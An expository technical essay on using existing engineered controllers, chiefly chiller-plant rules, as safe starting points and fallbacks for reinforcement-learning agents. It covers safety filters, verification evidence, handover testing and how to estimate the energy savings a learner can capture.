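# Existing engineering controllers as safe starting points for learning agents, and what the safe start costs in reward

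## Why learning starts from the controller already in service

A controller is a device or program that reads measurements from a physical system and adjusts the equipment in response. Chiller plants, vehicles, power equipment and telephone networks already run on controllers that engineers have shown to be safe by testing and, in some cases, by proof. In reinforcement learning, a program improves its choices by acting and measuring the results. On working equipment, such a program can start from nothing or from the controller already in service. The existing controller is a much safer start, but it may use far more energy than the task requires, and a program that has to stay close to its behavior may never do much better.

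### A chiller plant as a learning problem

A chiller plant cools the water that a large building uses to cool its air. Pumps send the cold water to coils around the building, where it absorbs heat from the air. The warmed water returns to the chiller, which works like a large refrigerator and moves the heat into a separate loop of condenser water. That loop runs to an outdoor cooling tower, where evaporation carries the heat away. Larger plants have several chillers, towers and pumps for capacity and backup. In *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022) describe two chiller plants that they put under the control of a learning program.

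Control happens in layers. At the bottom, feedback loops hold individual quantities at a target value, the *setpoint*. The usual design is the proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller, which computes a command u = Kp·e + Ki·∫e dt + Kd·de/dt from the error e, the setpoint minus the measured value. The correction grows with the size of the error, how long it has lasted and how fast it is changing. An engineer chooses the constants Kp, Ki and Kd. Haghighat Damavandi, Papurello and colleagues (2026), in *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control*, attribute PID's popularity to its simplicity, robustness and low cost. Many loops omit the derivative term. According to *From Data to Valves* (2026), building systems drive their chilled-water valves with proportional-integral loops that engineers tune once, at commissioning.

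A supervisory layer above the loops sets their setpoints and determines which machines run. In most chiller plants, this layer is a list of rules called the *sequence of operations*, which engineers write from experience and basic physics. In what follows, the *incumbent* is this engineered controller, which is already running the system when learning begins.

Reinforcement learning has its own vocabulary for the same plant. The *state* is the set of measurements that describe the plant at one moment; Luo and colleagues used 50, such as temperatures and flow rates, every five minutes. An *action* is one complete set of commands, in their case 12 numbers covering setpoints and on/off switches. A *policy* is a rule that assigns actions to states. The incumbent is a policy, called the *baseline policy* when engineers use it as the standard for a learner. The *learner* is the agent whose policy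 changes with data to raise *reward*, here the negative of the energy the plant uses in each five-minute step. *Constraints* are limits that the policy has to respect. The learner looks for the policy with the highest expected value of Σ γᵗ rₜ, where rₜ is the reward at step t and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count.

Luo and colleagues' learner took over choosing the setpoints and left the underlying feedback loops in place. There were 59 constraints on its commands and 24 on the sensor readings that followed. Software can check a command before sending it, but checking a limit on a future water temperature requires a prediction, which can be wrong.

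### Why the learner cannot simply experiment

A learner with no prior knowledge has to try actions to find out what they do. The textbook rule, ε-greedy, is to take a random action with a small probability ε and otherwise take the action that currently looks best. A learner that sets a whole plant every five minutes makes 288 decisions a day, so an ε of 5% means about 14 random settings a day. Some of these would stop a chiller that had started minutes earlier, although Luo and colleagues worked under a limit of one such switch every two hours. Others would starve a pump or leave the building hot.

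García and Fernández (2014), in *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a learner that explores at random must enter a damaging state before it can label that state as damaging. Tuning ε does not remove this difficulty. Their example is a hovering helicopter, which ε-greedy exploration may crash repeatedly.

Random exploration is also slow. If each of the 12 commands had only three possible levels, there would be 531,441 combinations. At 288 a day, the plant would need about five years to try each one once, without repeating any in different weather. A neural network can generalise between similar settings and so needs far fewer trials, but trials were still limited because the facility manager expected the learner to match the existing controller within a few weeks, and Luo and colleagues had no accurate simulator to train it in.

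### What the incumbent offers

A learning agent that starts from the existing controller behaves acceptably from the first day. García and Fernández first train a policy to imitate the baseline policy, then add small random noise to its actions. Without the noise, the policy causes no damage but also doesn't improve. *Comparative Field Deployment of Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (2025), a trial in home heating, also used imitation and describes the result as a "safe but suboptimal" start. The trial added a fixed ban on setpoints below 17°C that applied regardless of the learned policy's output.

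The existing controller has also left records that an agent can learn from. Luo and colleagues had just under a year of them, roughly ten times as much data as their learner generated. These records are a little less useful than their quantity suggests, because fixed rules repeat the same actions and so leave little evidence about alternatives.

If the learner misbehaves or a sensor feed breaks, the existing controller can serve as a *fallback*, which takes over when the learner's action cannot be shown to be safe. In the two cooling trials, a modified building management system could switch between its normal rules and external recommendations.

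Finally, the existing controller provides a standard for judging the learner. *A Joint Imitation-Reinforcement Learning Framework for Reduced Baseline Regret* (Dey, Pendurkar and colleagues, 2022) uses traffic signals as an example. An inefficient controller at a junction is worth improving, but a much worse one could jam a whole city while it learned. The paper defines *baseline regret* as the expected total of the learner's shortfalls in reward, measured against the existing controller at each step. Steps on which the learner does better count as zero, so they do not offset shortfalls on other steps.

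A learner has to be compared with the incumbent controller on constraints as well as reward. In *A Receding Horizon Reinforcement Learning Framework for Campus Chiller Energy Management* (2025), a learner for a university's chillers reached a mean coefficient of performance (cooling delivered per unit of electricity) of 8.81, against 8.03 for the rule-based incumbent. The learner also ran chillers below their minimum load more often than the incumbent did, for short periods when demand was very low. The paper claims superior constraint adherence overall, which is hard to reconcile with that result. Incumbents sometimes break their constraints too, so a learner's violations should be judged against the incumbent's record rather than against perfect compliance.

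### Verified safe is not near-optimal

Engineers can establish that a controller is safe without learning whether it is near-optimal. A controller is safe if it keeps the plant out of forbidden states from every starting state in some region and under every disturbance within stated bounds. Near-optimality depends on how the controller compares with every other controller that could have run the plant.

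Luo and colleagues plotted chiller power against building load under similar outdoor conditions, with one or two chillers running. Two chillers drew more power than one at about 200 tons of load (a ton of cooling is roughly 3.5 kW), but less at 800 tons. A rule that always ran two could meet the demand at both loads, but it would waste electricity whenever demand was low.

Engineers have reasons to accept waste of this kind. They can check a short list of rules by working out the worst case for each branch and testing it, but a neural network that sets 12 quantities jointly from 50 readings has no branches to check. Efficient rules also take a lot of work to write by hand, because the best combination of setpoints depends on the weather, the load and the condition of the equipment. Luo and colleagues consider it very hard to come close to the optimum in all conditions.

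Wide margins cover what the engineer has not modelled. An engineer who sets the chilled water a few degrees colder than the load normally needs allows for a hot afternoon, a temperature sensor that has drifted and a heat exchanger clogged with scale, without modelling any of them. Drift and scale are ordinary events, and Luo and colleagues describe both. However, the margin makes the compressor do extra work in all the hours when nothing unusual happens.

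Some of the existing controller's waste does not make the system safer. Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues note that fixed setpoints cannot respond promptly when weather and load change quickly. In the cooling trials, the learner sometimes made colder condenser water than the existing controller's rules did. The cooling towers then used more power, but the chillers ran more efficiently and total consumption fell. Overall savings across the two full trials were 9% and 13%. García and Fernández assume in their method that the safe baseline policy is suboptimal, since "otherwise, learning would be pointless".

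### Splitting the distance to the optimum

Comparing the existing controller with the best conceivable one mixes losses that a learner can recover with losses that it cannot. A hypothetical plant shows how to separate them. Its existing controller uses 100 units of energy a day. The best policy would use 80 if engineers ignored every safety constraint, and the best policy that meets the constraints uses 85. The learner also has to use some protective method, and any such method may block a few safe policies. The best policy left unblocked uses 88.

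| Policy | Energy per day | Saving over the row above | Name of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incumbent | 100 | – | – |
| Best policy under protection | 88 | 12 | reachable gain |
| Best safe policy | 85 | 3 | cost of protection |
| Unconstrained best policy | 80 | 5 | price of safety |

The distance of 20 is then 5 + 3 + 12. The *price of safety*, 5, is the reward given up because the constraints rule out the unconstrained best policy. The *cost of protection*, 3, is the further reward lost because the protective method also blocks some safe policies. A learner can gain the remaining 12 with this plant, these constraints and this form of protection. The *reward gap* is the long-run reward of the best safe policy minus that of the incumbent, so it excludes the price of safety. Here it is 15, the sum of the 12 a learner can gain and the 3 lost to protection.

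Each part takes a different kind of work to reduce. More training can bring the plant from 100 towards 88. Engineers can get it below 88 only by improving the protection, for instance with a better model of the plant. Getting below 85 requires changing the constraints or the equipment.

The amount of reward lost to safety depends on how strict the constraints are. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) requires the probability of ever entering a failure state to be exactly zero. Much other research limits the average amount of violation, which still allows a rare disaster. On the same plant, a limit on the average may allow policies that the zero-probability rule excludes, and the 85 would then move closer to 80. In the cooling trials, the limits on commands were absolute, while the sensor limits allowed a small amount of violation.

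In principle, protection need not reduce reward. Oh and colleagues study a *safety filter*, a component that checks each proposed action and replaces unacceptable ones. They consider the largest set of states from which some policy can keep the system safe forever, and a perfect filter that intervenes only when an action could take the system out of that set. They prove that a learning algorithm that converges on ordinary problems also converges behind this filter, and that the resulting policy does as well in the long run as the best safe policy. On the invented plant, 88 would become 85.

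The proof assumes that a perfect filter exists and that the plant's behaviour does not change over time, but real chillers clog and their sensors drift. A perfect filter also requires knowing the whole safe set, which is difficult for a plant that lacks even an accurate simulator. Oh and colleagues tested the theory on simulated tasks, where they saw no violations during training and the filtered learners ended up performing at least as well as unfiltered ones. This suggests that protection need not reduce reward, but it does not estimate how much reward would be lost on a real plant. They acknowledge that an overly restrictive safe set can hold performance down.

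Luo and colleagues ran into that problem in practice. They and Trane, the company that supplied the building management systems, had written constraints specifically for the learner, and at some steps these left it with no permitted action. Several times the incumbent took actions that the learner would also have chosen if its constraints had allowed them. The engineers relaxed the constraints. Otherwise, the best policy available to the learner might have been worse than the incumbent, making the reachable gain negative. A protective method that always accepts the incumbent's own action prevents this, because the learner can always fall back on doing what the incumbent does.

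All these figures are long-run daily rates, so they leave out what the plant uses while the agent is still learning. Suppose the invented plant used 106 units a day during 30 days of exploration and then settled at 88. Over those 30 days it would have used 18 more units a day than under the best permitted policy, or 540 in all; this total is the *regret*. It would also have used 180 more units than under the incumbent, and would take another 15 days to recover them. Only the 100 in the table is read from a meter, so engineers have to estimate the other three figures.

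### The same trade in ARIA's Safeguarded AI thesis

A safe but less capable controller held in reserve also appears in research policy. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funder, runs a £59 million programme on mathematical guarantees for AI systems. In the programme's original thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, Dalrymple (2024) called for a high-performance policy and a "backup" policy that the system would switch to whenever verification of the first failed. The backup would give up some task performance for stronger guarantees in a wider range of situations. Dalrymple also listed an existing predictor or controller among the criteria for a suitable application, so that researchers could compare new systems with it quantitatively.

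ARIA has since cancelled the machine-learning part of the programme, which had £18 million set aside and included the work on backup policies. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that general AI models were improving faster than he had expected and would probably soon acquire many of the abilities that part of the programme was meant to develop. ARIA then dropped a planned funding call for applications in physical systems, though existing projects will run to completion, according to its *Safeguarded AI* page of June 2026.

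Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* set out the programme's current thesis in May 2026, and it puts cybersecurity first. The thesis keeps the older design as one possible form for later physical applications. That design combines a main controller, a monitor that runs alongside it and a backup controller, with guarantees for the three as a whole. By December 2026, ARIA was using its *Safeguarded AI* page to invite proposals for security software with machine-checked proofs. The programme is due to finish at the end of 2027.

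## Checking what the incumbent's safety evidence covers

A design with a backup controller, like the one in ARIA's thesis, depends on evidence that the backup is safe. The evidence for an incumbent may be a mathematical proof, certification to a standard or a record of service. Engineers usually gathered it while the incumbent ran the plant alone. Once a learner shares control of the plant, the incumbent may have to take over in conditions that the evidence doesn't cover.

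### Mathematical proof

A set of states is *forward invariant* if a plant that starts in the set always stays there under the incumbent's control. If the set also contains no unsafe states, the incumbent is safe from every starting state in it, including states the plant has never visited.

Engineers can prove that a controller keeps a system out of unsafe states by using a *barrier function* B, which assigns a number to each state. Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025), in *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, require B to be at least 0 in every starting state and negative in every unsafe one. Wherever B ≥ 0, it must also satisfy dB/dt + α(B) ≥ 0, where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. Where B = 0, this condition becomes dB/dt ≥ 0, so B cannot become negative.

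In an invented example, a chilled-water loop must stay at or below 12°C. The incumbent cools it by 0.5°C an hour for every degree the sensor reads above 7°C, while the building heats it by d°C an hour, where d is at most 2. If B = 12 − T, where T is the temperature, and α(B) = 0.5B, the left side of the condition is at least 2.5 − d. This is positive, so the loop stays within its limit from any start at or below 12°C.

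This proof no longer holds if its assumptions are modestly wrong. A load of 3°C an hour would take the loop to 13°C. At the assumed maximum load, the loop would settle at 12.5°C if the sensor read 1.5°C too low, and would reach about 12.7°C if scale buildup cut the cooling rate from 0.5 to 0.35.

A *Lyapunov function* proves that a plant settles at its target. Its value, rather like energy, keeps falling until the plant gets there, so every region in which it lies below a fixed value is forward invariant. *Reachability analysis* can work backward from the unsafe states. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) describes a version in which a computer marks a state as dangerous if some disturbance can force the plant from there into an unsafe or already marked state, whatever the controller does. The computer repeats this until it finds no more dangerous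 states. To check an incumbent, engineers allow only the incumbent's own action in each state, so the dangerous set can grow but not shrink.

All these methods need much more computation as the number of state variables grows. With 100 grid points per variable, a check over six variables needs a trillion points. Henzinger and colleagues instead check a certificate during operation, and only over the states the plant could reach in the next few moments. Their monitor can trigger a fail-safe before the plant leaves the region where the certificate holds.

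Even a careful proof covers only a model of the system. Könighofer and colleagues stress that a safety mechanism doesn't protect against hazards its model omits. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, add that proofs themselves contain mistakes, and that finding one leaves the true failure rate unknown.

### Certification to a standard

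Certification is mostly evidence about how engineers built a controller. In civil aviation, each function has an assurance level from A to E, and level A requires the most rigorous process (Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues, 2023, *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems*). The software standard DO-178C sets 71 objectives at level A (Littlewood and Strigini, 2014, *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*), but meeting them does not establish a failure rate. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) quotes the standard's warning about this.

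IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems, has four safety integrity levels (SILs), each tied to a band of failure rates. But Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in their follow-up *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, found that the standard's users don't agree on what they can claim after building to a given level. They regard good practice as evidence that software may contain no faults at all. Software without faults never fails, so an assessor who is 90% confident that there are none can be at least 90% confident of failure-free operation over any period, but justifying the initial 90% is hard. If a development method has succeeded on all n of its previous projects and the assessor knows nothing else, Littlewood and Strigini's 1993 paper gives the probability of success on the next one as (n + 1)/(n + 2), which is about 92% after ten projects.

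A certificate also applies to a particular role. Aviation guidance allows a level A main function to have a level C backup if the two are sufficiently independent. Fenn and colleagues suggest reversing the levels when the main function uses machine learning, so the backup needs level A. An incumbent certified at level C would then need more evidence to serve as the backup, even if its code had not changed.

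### What a clean service record supports

Suppose a controller has run for n hours without a dangerous failure. If failures arrive independently at a constant average rate of λ an hour, the probability of seeing none in n hours is e^(−λn). This falls to 5% when λn = ln 20, or about 3. Any higher rate would have produced at least one failure with a probability above 95%, so 3/n is the 95% upper bound on λ. The 99% upper bound is 4.6/n.

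A million hours without a failure therefore support a claim that the failure rate is at most about 3 per million hours. The usual limit for catastrophic failures in civil aircraft is one in a billion hours, and supporting that claim requires three billion failure-free hours. A single machine would take about 342,000 years to run that long, and a thousand identical machines would take 342 years.

Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion in 1993 by a different argument. An observer who has seen t₀ hours without a failure, and has no other information, should assign a probability of t₀/(t₀ + t) to another t hours without one. After a million failure-free hours, the chance of a second million is therefore 50%. An assessor who wants to claim much higher reliability needs strong evidence beyond the operating record.

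Engineers make a *proven-in-use* argument when they cite a product's service history as grounds for using it somewhere new. *Basic requirements for proven-in-use arguments* (Schäbe and Braband, 2015) applies the arithmetic to the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in at least six incidents between 1985 and 1987. The paper estimates that the machines had delivered about 50,000 treatments without incident before the first overdose, and it counts each treatment as an hour. The lowest safety integrity level (SIL 1) would have required 300,000 hours. The table that Daniels and Tudor reproduce from IEC 61508 gives three million hours, ten times as many, because it uses the strictest failure rate in the SIL 1 band instead of the loosest.

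According to Ladkin (2015), in *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software*, the formula is valid only if future inputs have the same distribution as the recorded ones, the probability of failure does not depend on how long the software has been running, and someone has detected and logged every failure. These conditions are easy to break unknowingly. Ladkin describes software whose developer was sure that it did not depend on GPS, but which soon stopped working properly when assessors switched on a GPS jammer.

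Daniels and Tudor doubt that the method suits software at all. Their example is a program that mishandles 29 February. If it starts on 1 March 2016, it runs for 35,040 hours without failure and then fails on 29 February 2020. Littlewood and Strigini answered this kind of objection in 2011. They argued that failure remains uncertain whether or not anyone puts a number on it, and that probability is the natural way to reason about that uncertainty. Both sides agree that a record applies only to the conditions that produced it, which is the essential point for an incumbent about to work with a learner. Those conditions may also have been undemanding. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) lists easy inputs among the possible reasons for a long run of successes.

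Engineers therefore have to recover the assumptions behind each piece of evidence before they rely on it.

| Assumption | Behind a proof | Behind a certificate | Behind a service record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plant model | Equations and constants | Approved equipment and software version | Dates of repairs, retuning and replacements |
| Disturbances | Largest load and weather changes allowed | Hazards in the safety analysis | Loads and weather that occurred |
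| Sensors | Greatest error and delay | Specified instruments and fault checks | Calibrations, outages and gaps in the log |
| Operating range | States in the invariant set | Approved modes and limits | States visited, and how often |

### Taking over from a state the incumbent never reached

The engineers of the Ariane 5 rocket reused a subsystem from Ariane 4. According to Schäbe and Braband, they tested it less because of its history on Ariane 4. The original engineers had left one variable unprotected against out-of-range values because they believed physical limits kept it small. On its 1996 test flight, Ariane 5 accelerated horizontally faster than Ariane 4 had, and the main and backup computers both crashed.

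A learner can put an incumbent in the same position even if nobody changes the equipment or the incumbent itself. The incumbent's own decisions keep the plant in a small part of its possible range, so its safety record covers only that part. The proof for the invented chilled-water loop assumed that the chiller could run. Suppose the incumbent never stops the chiller while the water is warm, so its record, though genuine, includes no such stops. A learner trying to save energy stops the chiller at 11.5°C, then loses a sensor feed and hands control to the incumbent. If the chiller has to rest for two hours after each stop, the incumbent cannot cool the water, and a load of 2°C an hour takes it past 12°C in 15 minutes.

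The incumbent's internal memory can also cause problems. If a proportional-integral loop keeps adding up error while the learner operates the valve, the loop may take over with a very large total and drive the valve fully open.

Engineers need to establish the *recoverable region*, the set of states from which the incumbent is shown to keep the system safe if it takes over. Computing this region is part of designing the switch. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) counts a state as recoverable if the backup policy can, with high probability, return the plant to a proven invariant set within N steps. *Recoverability, Not Invariance* (2026), which studies robots, certifies the recovery behavior but does not require certification of the controller in normal use, which may be aggressive or experimental.

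Evidence of this kind has to hold whatever the learner does, which is a much stricter requirement than holding on the incumbent's usual runs. Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, show that a safety check can fail when a learner keeps submitting actions until one passes. If the check wrongly accepts an unsafe action 5% of the time, all the submitted actions are unsafe and the errors are independent, the check lets one through 40% of the time within ten tries and 92% within fifty. The remedy is to control the probability that the whole set of acceptable actions contains any unsafe one. Wan and colleagues prove that the total risk over a run is then at most the sum of these probabilities at each step, plus the residual risk in the fallback's certificate. This bound does not depend on the learner's behavior. However, the fallback's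 certificate must hold for every learner, and a service record cannot show that it does.

When an incumbent controller becomes a fallback, the unit for measuring its reliability also changes, from hours to takeovers. *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* distinguishes continuous controllers, whose requirements engineers state as failures per hour, from protection systems, which have a probability of failure each time they are called on. A fallback acts as a protection system, and a million hours of continuous control may include no takeovers. By Ladkin's figures, claiming less than one failure in 1,000 takeovers with 95% confidence requires 3,000 takeovers without a failure.

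To collect them, engineers can start the incumbent in states that the learner produced. *Can Agents Run Relay Race with Strangers?* (2023) does something similar in training, sometimes starting an agent from states that other trained agents have reached. For a takeover test, the starting states should include ordinary handovers from simulation, the worst handovers that a search can find, and handovers that coincide with a sensor or equipment fault. Each start has to reproduce timers and integral terms as well as temperatures and flows. The incumbent then runs under the heaviest permitted load until the plant breaks a limit or returns to states that the existing evidence covers. A test shorter than the chiller's two-hour rest could miss the failure described above.

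The handover signal needs testing too. Fenn and colleagues list guidewords for finding software failures, and these apply directly to this signal. It may never come, come when it isn't wanted, come too early or too late, or carry the wrong value. Simulation makes it practical to run thousands of such tests, but as Littlewood and Strigini noted in 2011, doubt then shifts to whether the simulator and the pass criteria are right.

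Test results hold for the handovers engineers sampled, but retraining the learner can change which handovers occur. Engineers must then repeat the tests or restrict every version of the learner to a region already checked. On the live plant, they can begin with mild handovers and an operator present, and update the estimated probability of success after each one. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (2024) makes this kind of update using counts of how often a learned perception system disengaged when it should have. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes staged deployment for vehicles, which contains early risk while evidence accumulates.

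The incumbent's old record may still be partial evidence of safety. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, consider a self-driving vehicle with a clean winter record that now has to drive in summer. They assume that the assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous than winter. In their example, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios can replace about 120 summer ones, and further winter driving adds less and less. This credit depends on the assessor's 90% confidence. A learner that hands over when it is in difficulty gives the incumbent harder states than usual, so an assessor would struggle to justify similar confidence that takeovers are no more dangerous than the incumbent's normal operation.

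### Writing down the rules that operators carry in their heads

Some of the knowledge that keeps a plant safe is not in any specification. For example, an operator may know that one pump rattles below 40% speed. The incumbent controller avoids lower speeds only because somebody chose its settings with the rattle in mind, and a learner will run the pump at 35% if that saves power. Fenn and colleagues observe that even in aviation, much of the knowledge about arranging systems safely stays with practitioners and the people who wrote the standards.

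To turn such a remark into a constraint, the engineer needs to know the quantity, its limit, when the limit applies and how long the equipment can tolerate a breach. The remark about the rattle might become "speed at least 40% whenever the pump runs, except in the first 60 seconds after a start". The engineer should also record the reason for the rule, because if the cause was a worn bearing, the rule can lapse when someone replaces it.

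*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) recommends writing each component's assumptions and expected behavior as a contract. The assumptions can include sensor quality, delays and the permitted operating conditions. Large AI models could draft these contracts from existing documents and point out missing assumptions. Other tools would then have to check that the contracts are consistent, trace to real requirements and match the system's observed behavior. Rules that nobody wrote down would still have to come from interviews. The paper is a research agenda.

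Replaying the incumbent's logs against the draft rules exposes many mistakes. If the incumbent has broken a rule for years without harm, the rule may be too strict or lack an exception. The incumbent may also have been running with less margin than anyone realized. In one chiller plant, for example, the existing rules broke some of their stated limits.

Rules contradict each other when no available action satisfies all of them. Suppose one rule forbids switching a chiller more than once in two hours and another forbids running it below its minimum load. If demand collapses half an hour after the chiller starts, the two rules cannot both be met. Luo and colleagues' learner sometimes had no permitted action because of such conflicts. Before deployment, engineers can search the logs and simulated states for these cases and decide which rule takes priority.

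Omissions are harder to find because there is no rule to break. One sign is that operators keep overriding a learner that is within all its limits. Another is a setting that the rules allow but the incumbent has never used. Showing operators a list of these settings before the learner can choose them is often a better way to find out why they were never used than trying them on the plant. Assessors can also disturb something that everyone believes is irrelevant, as they did with the GPS jammer.

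When the plant changes, its measurements drift from the model's predictions. In the invented loop, scaling would make the water settle at a higher temperature under the same load, and the incumbent might start to break a rule it had always kept. The proof then needs new constants. Schäbe and Braband usually treat a component as a different one after a bug fix, so its clean hours restart from zero.

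### Guarantees for every run and limits on the average

A per-trajectory guarantee limits the probability of any violation during a run to at most δ, and an absolute guarantee sets δ to zero. An average limit requires E[Σ cₜ] ≤ D, where cₜ is the safety cost at step t, such as minutes of overly warm water, and D is the permitted total.

These can allow very different behavior. Suppose the limit is an average of one minute of warm water a day. A controller with 999 perfect days and one day with 1,000 warm minutes meets it exactly. The limit does restrict disasters somewhat, since it allows a 1,000-minute failure on at most one day in 1,000. But a year's log would contain no such day about 69% of the time, so the measured average could look excellent.

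The *safety margin* is the permitted limit minus a policy's expected safety cost. If the limit is one warm minute a day, an incumbent that averages 0.4 has a margin of 0.6 minutes. A learner might use that margin for a few harmless extra seconds each afternoon or for a rare failure lasting hours, and both can produce the same average.

Limits on individual steps can be misleading too. Könighofer and colleagues give an example in which the total risk over four steps must not exceed 10%. At each step, a risky action has a 10% chance of disaster, and a safe action has none. A filter that checks only whether the controller can still keep the future risk within 10% will allow the risky action every time. A learner that takes it at all four steps has a 1 − 0.9⁴ chance of disaster, or about 34%.

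Adding up the risks avoids this, but the risk allowed at each step becomes tiny. A controller that makes 288 decisions a day makes 105,120 a year. With a risk of one in a million at each decision, Wan and colleagues' bound allows a total risk of about 10.5% a year, not counting the fallback's residual risk.

If the incumbent's proof rules out all violations but the learner only has to meet a limit on average, part of the learner's higher reward may come from taking more risk rather than from better control.

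## Measuring the reward the incumbent leaves unclaimed

A learner can also look better than the incumbent because it ran in milder weather or was compared with badly tuned rules. These effects can be larger than the real saving. Engineers can't measure the reward gap directly with a meter, but they can estimate its limits beforehand with a model of the plant, then run a live trial to measure how much of the gap a learner captures.

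### Estimating the gap in simulation

Engineers can use a simulator to test conventional rules and a learning agent under the same weather and load. *LC-Opt* (Naug, Guillen and colleagues, 2025) adapts a detailed simulation of the liquid cooling for Frontier, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. Server heat and outdoor weather are outside inputs to the model, so researchers can repeat them for each controller.

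If a simulated controller stays within the limits and earns more reward than the incumbent, the difference is a lower bound on the reward the incumbent leaves unclaimed, to the extent that the model is accurate. In a small model, engineers can compute the best policy exactly by *dynamic programming*, which uses known probabilities to find the best action in every state. In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, Rawat (2026) found that dynamic programming generally matched or beat reinforcement learning wherever the exact computation was possible. A plant with 50 measurements is much too large for dynamic programming.

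Much of the published evidence comes from simulation. Ullah, Begum and Ullah (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers*, classified 28 studies of data-center control and found that 18 had tested their methods only in simulation, while five had tested them on physical hardware or at a production site. The counts are rough because a single coder worked from abstracts.

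A large reported saving is worth checking against the efficiency gain behind it. In the benchmark results of *A Receding Horizon Reinforcement Learning Framework for Campus Chiller Energy Management*, the learner used 66.49 MWh and the university's rules used 92.35 MWh, a saving of 28%. If the learner got about 10% more cooling from each unit of electricity than the rules did, in line with the averages given earlier, better efficiency would account for a saving of only about 9%. The rest would require the learner to have delivered about 21% less cooling. The paper credits part of the saving to a closer match between cooling supply and demand, but that part is a real gain only if about 21% of the cooling the rules delivered was unneeded.

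Recorded data cannot replace a simulator or a live test, because it contains the plant's response only to the commands it received. *Trustworthy and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Energy-Efficient Process Control* (2025) trained a learner in simulation to run a factory's compressed-air system and evaluated it on the factory's operating data. The estimated saving over the installed controller was about 4%, achieved by holding a lower average pressure. The learner kept the pressure below the upper limit of 8 bar, but the greater risk in lowering pressure is that tools stop working properly. A live test would show whether that happens.

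### Perfect foresight as an upper bound

Engineers can also calculate a ceiling on the gap. They take a record w of the weather, loads and prices over some period, and let an optimizer choose the best commands with the whole record known in advance. Call the resulting reward V(w). A real controller, which knows only the past and a forecast, cannot do better on the same record, because the optimizer could have copied its commands. Averaged over many records, this gives

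reward gap ≤ E[V(w)] − E[R(w)],

where R(w) is the incumbent's reward. The optimizer has to obey the same constraints as the real controllers. If a constraint limits only the average violation, it must apply across all the records together, since a permitted policy may exceed the average on some of them.

This ceiling can be far too high. Suppose a plant has to decide at noon whether to start a second chiller, and hot and mild afternoons are equally likely. The table gives the afternoon's energy use in kWh.

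| Decision | Hot afternoon | Mild afternoon | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start at noon | 1,000 | 900 | 950 |
| Wait | 1,240 | 700 | 970 |
| Perfect foresight | 1,000 | 700 | 850 |

Without a forecast, no controller can beat the 950 kWh average of an incumbent that always starts the chiller, so the gap is zero even though the incumbent appears to waste 100 kWh. With a forecast that is right 80% of the time, a controller could cut the average to 894 kWh, so the forecast may be the better investment. In the campus benchmark, a learner that considered only recent conditions used 74.35 MWh, about 8 MWh more than the one that planned ahead with a load forecast.

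The two estimates give a lower and an upper bound on the gap. In the invented plant from the first section, the incumbent used 100 units and the best safe policy used 85. If a simulated controller used 89 and perfect foresight 81, engineers would know that the gap was between 11 and 19 units. If the upper bound is small, engineers have a good reason to keep the incumbent as it is.

Errors in the model carry over to both figures. The ceiling is also less reliable when machines switch on and off, because a solver may stop at a schedule that is good but not the best. Engineers then need the solver's bound on how much better any schedule could be.

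### Choosing a fair incumbent

Percentage savings depend heavily on the controller they are measured against. *Comparative Field Deployment of Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* tested its learner for a month in an occupied house against a constant temperature setting. A timer that lowered the temperature at night might also have saved energy. The trial included a much harder comparison too, *model predictive control*, which repeatedly plans ahead with a model of the building and carries out only the first step of each plan.

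Before their cooling trials, Luo and colleagues had engineers tune the rules as part of preparing the buildings for the learner. They infer that the learner would probably save more at an average plant, where nobody has done this work. That is likely, but retuning the rules would achieve some of the extra saving without a learner. If retuning cut the invented plant's use from 100 units to 94, a learner that reached 88 would save 6.4% against the tuned rules and 12% against the old ones, with half of the 12% coming from the retuning.

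Maintenance raises the same problem. At one point in the cooling trials, the temperature sensors in the chillers read 2°F higher than the sensor on the main supply pipe. The learner compensated by setting the chillers to 47°F when the supply limit was 45°F. This saved energy, but a technician could have saved the same energy by checking the sensors against a reference thermometer and correcting the error.

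Reports of headline savings often omit these details. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) cites a 40% cut in Google's cooling energy, which researchers reported in 2016 and others later criticized for lacking peer review and reproducibility. It also cites savings of 14% to 21% from a learning agent in a production data center. A reader cannot rank these results without knowing how well the previous controllers performed.

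### Why weather and load have to match

Suppose the incumbent draws 1,000 kW in mild hours and 2,000 kW in hot ones, while the learner draws 900 kW and 1,960 kW. The learner saves 10% in mild hours and 2% in hot ones. In a season when 70% of hours are mild, its hourly percentage saving averages 0.7 × 10% + 0.3 × 2% = 7.6%.

Now suppose that 80% of the learner's hours in the trial were mild, but only 60% of the incumbent's were. The learner would average 1,112 kW and the incumbent 1,400 kW, so the learner would appear to save 20.6%. If these shares were reversed, with both controllers unchanged, the learner would average 1,324 kW and the incumbent 1,200 kW, so the learner would appear to use 10% more.

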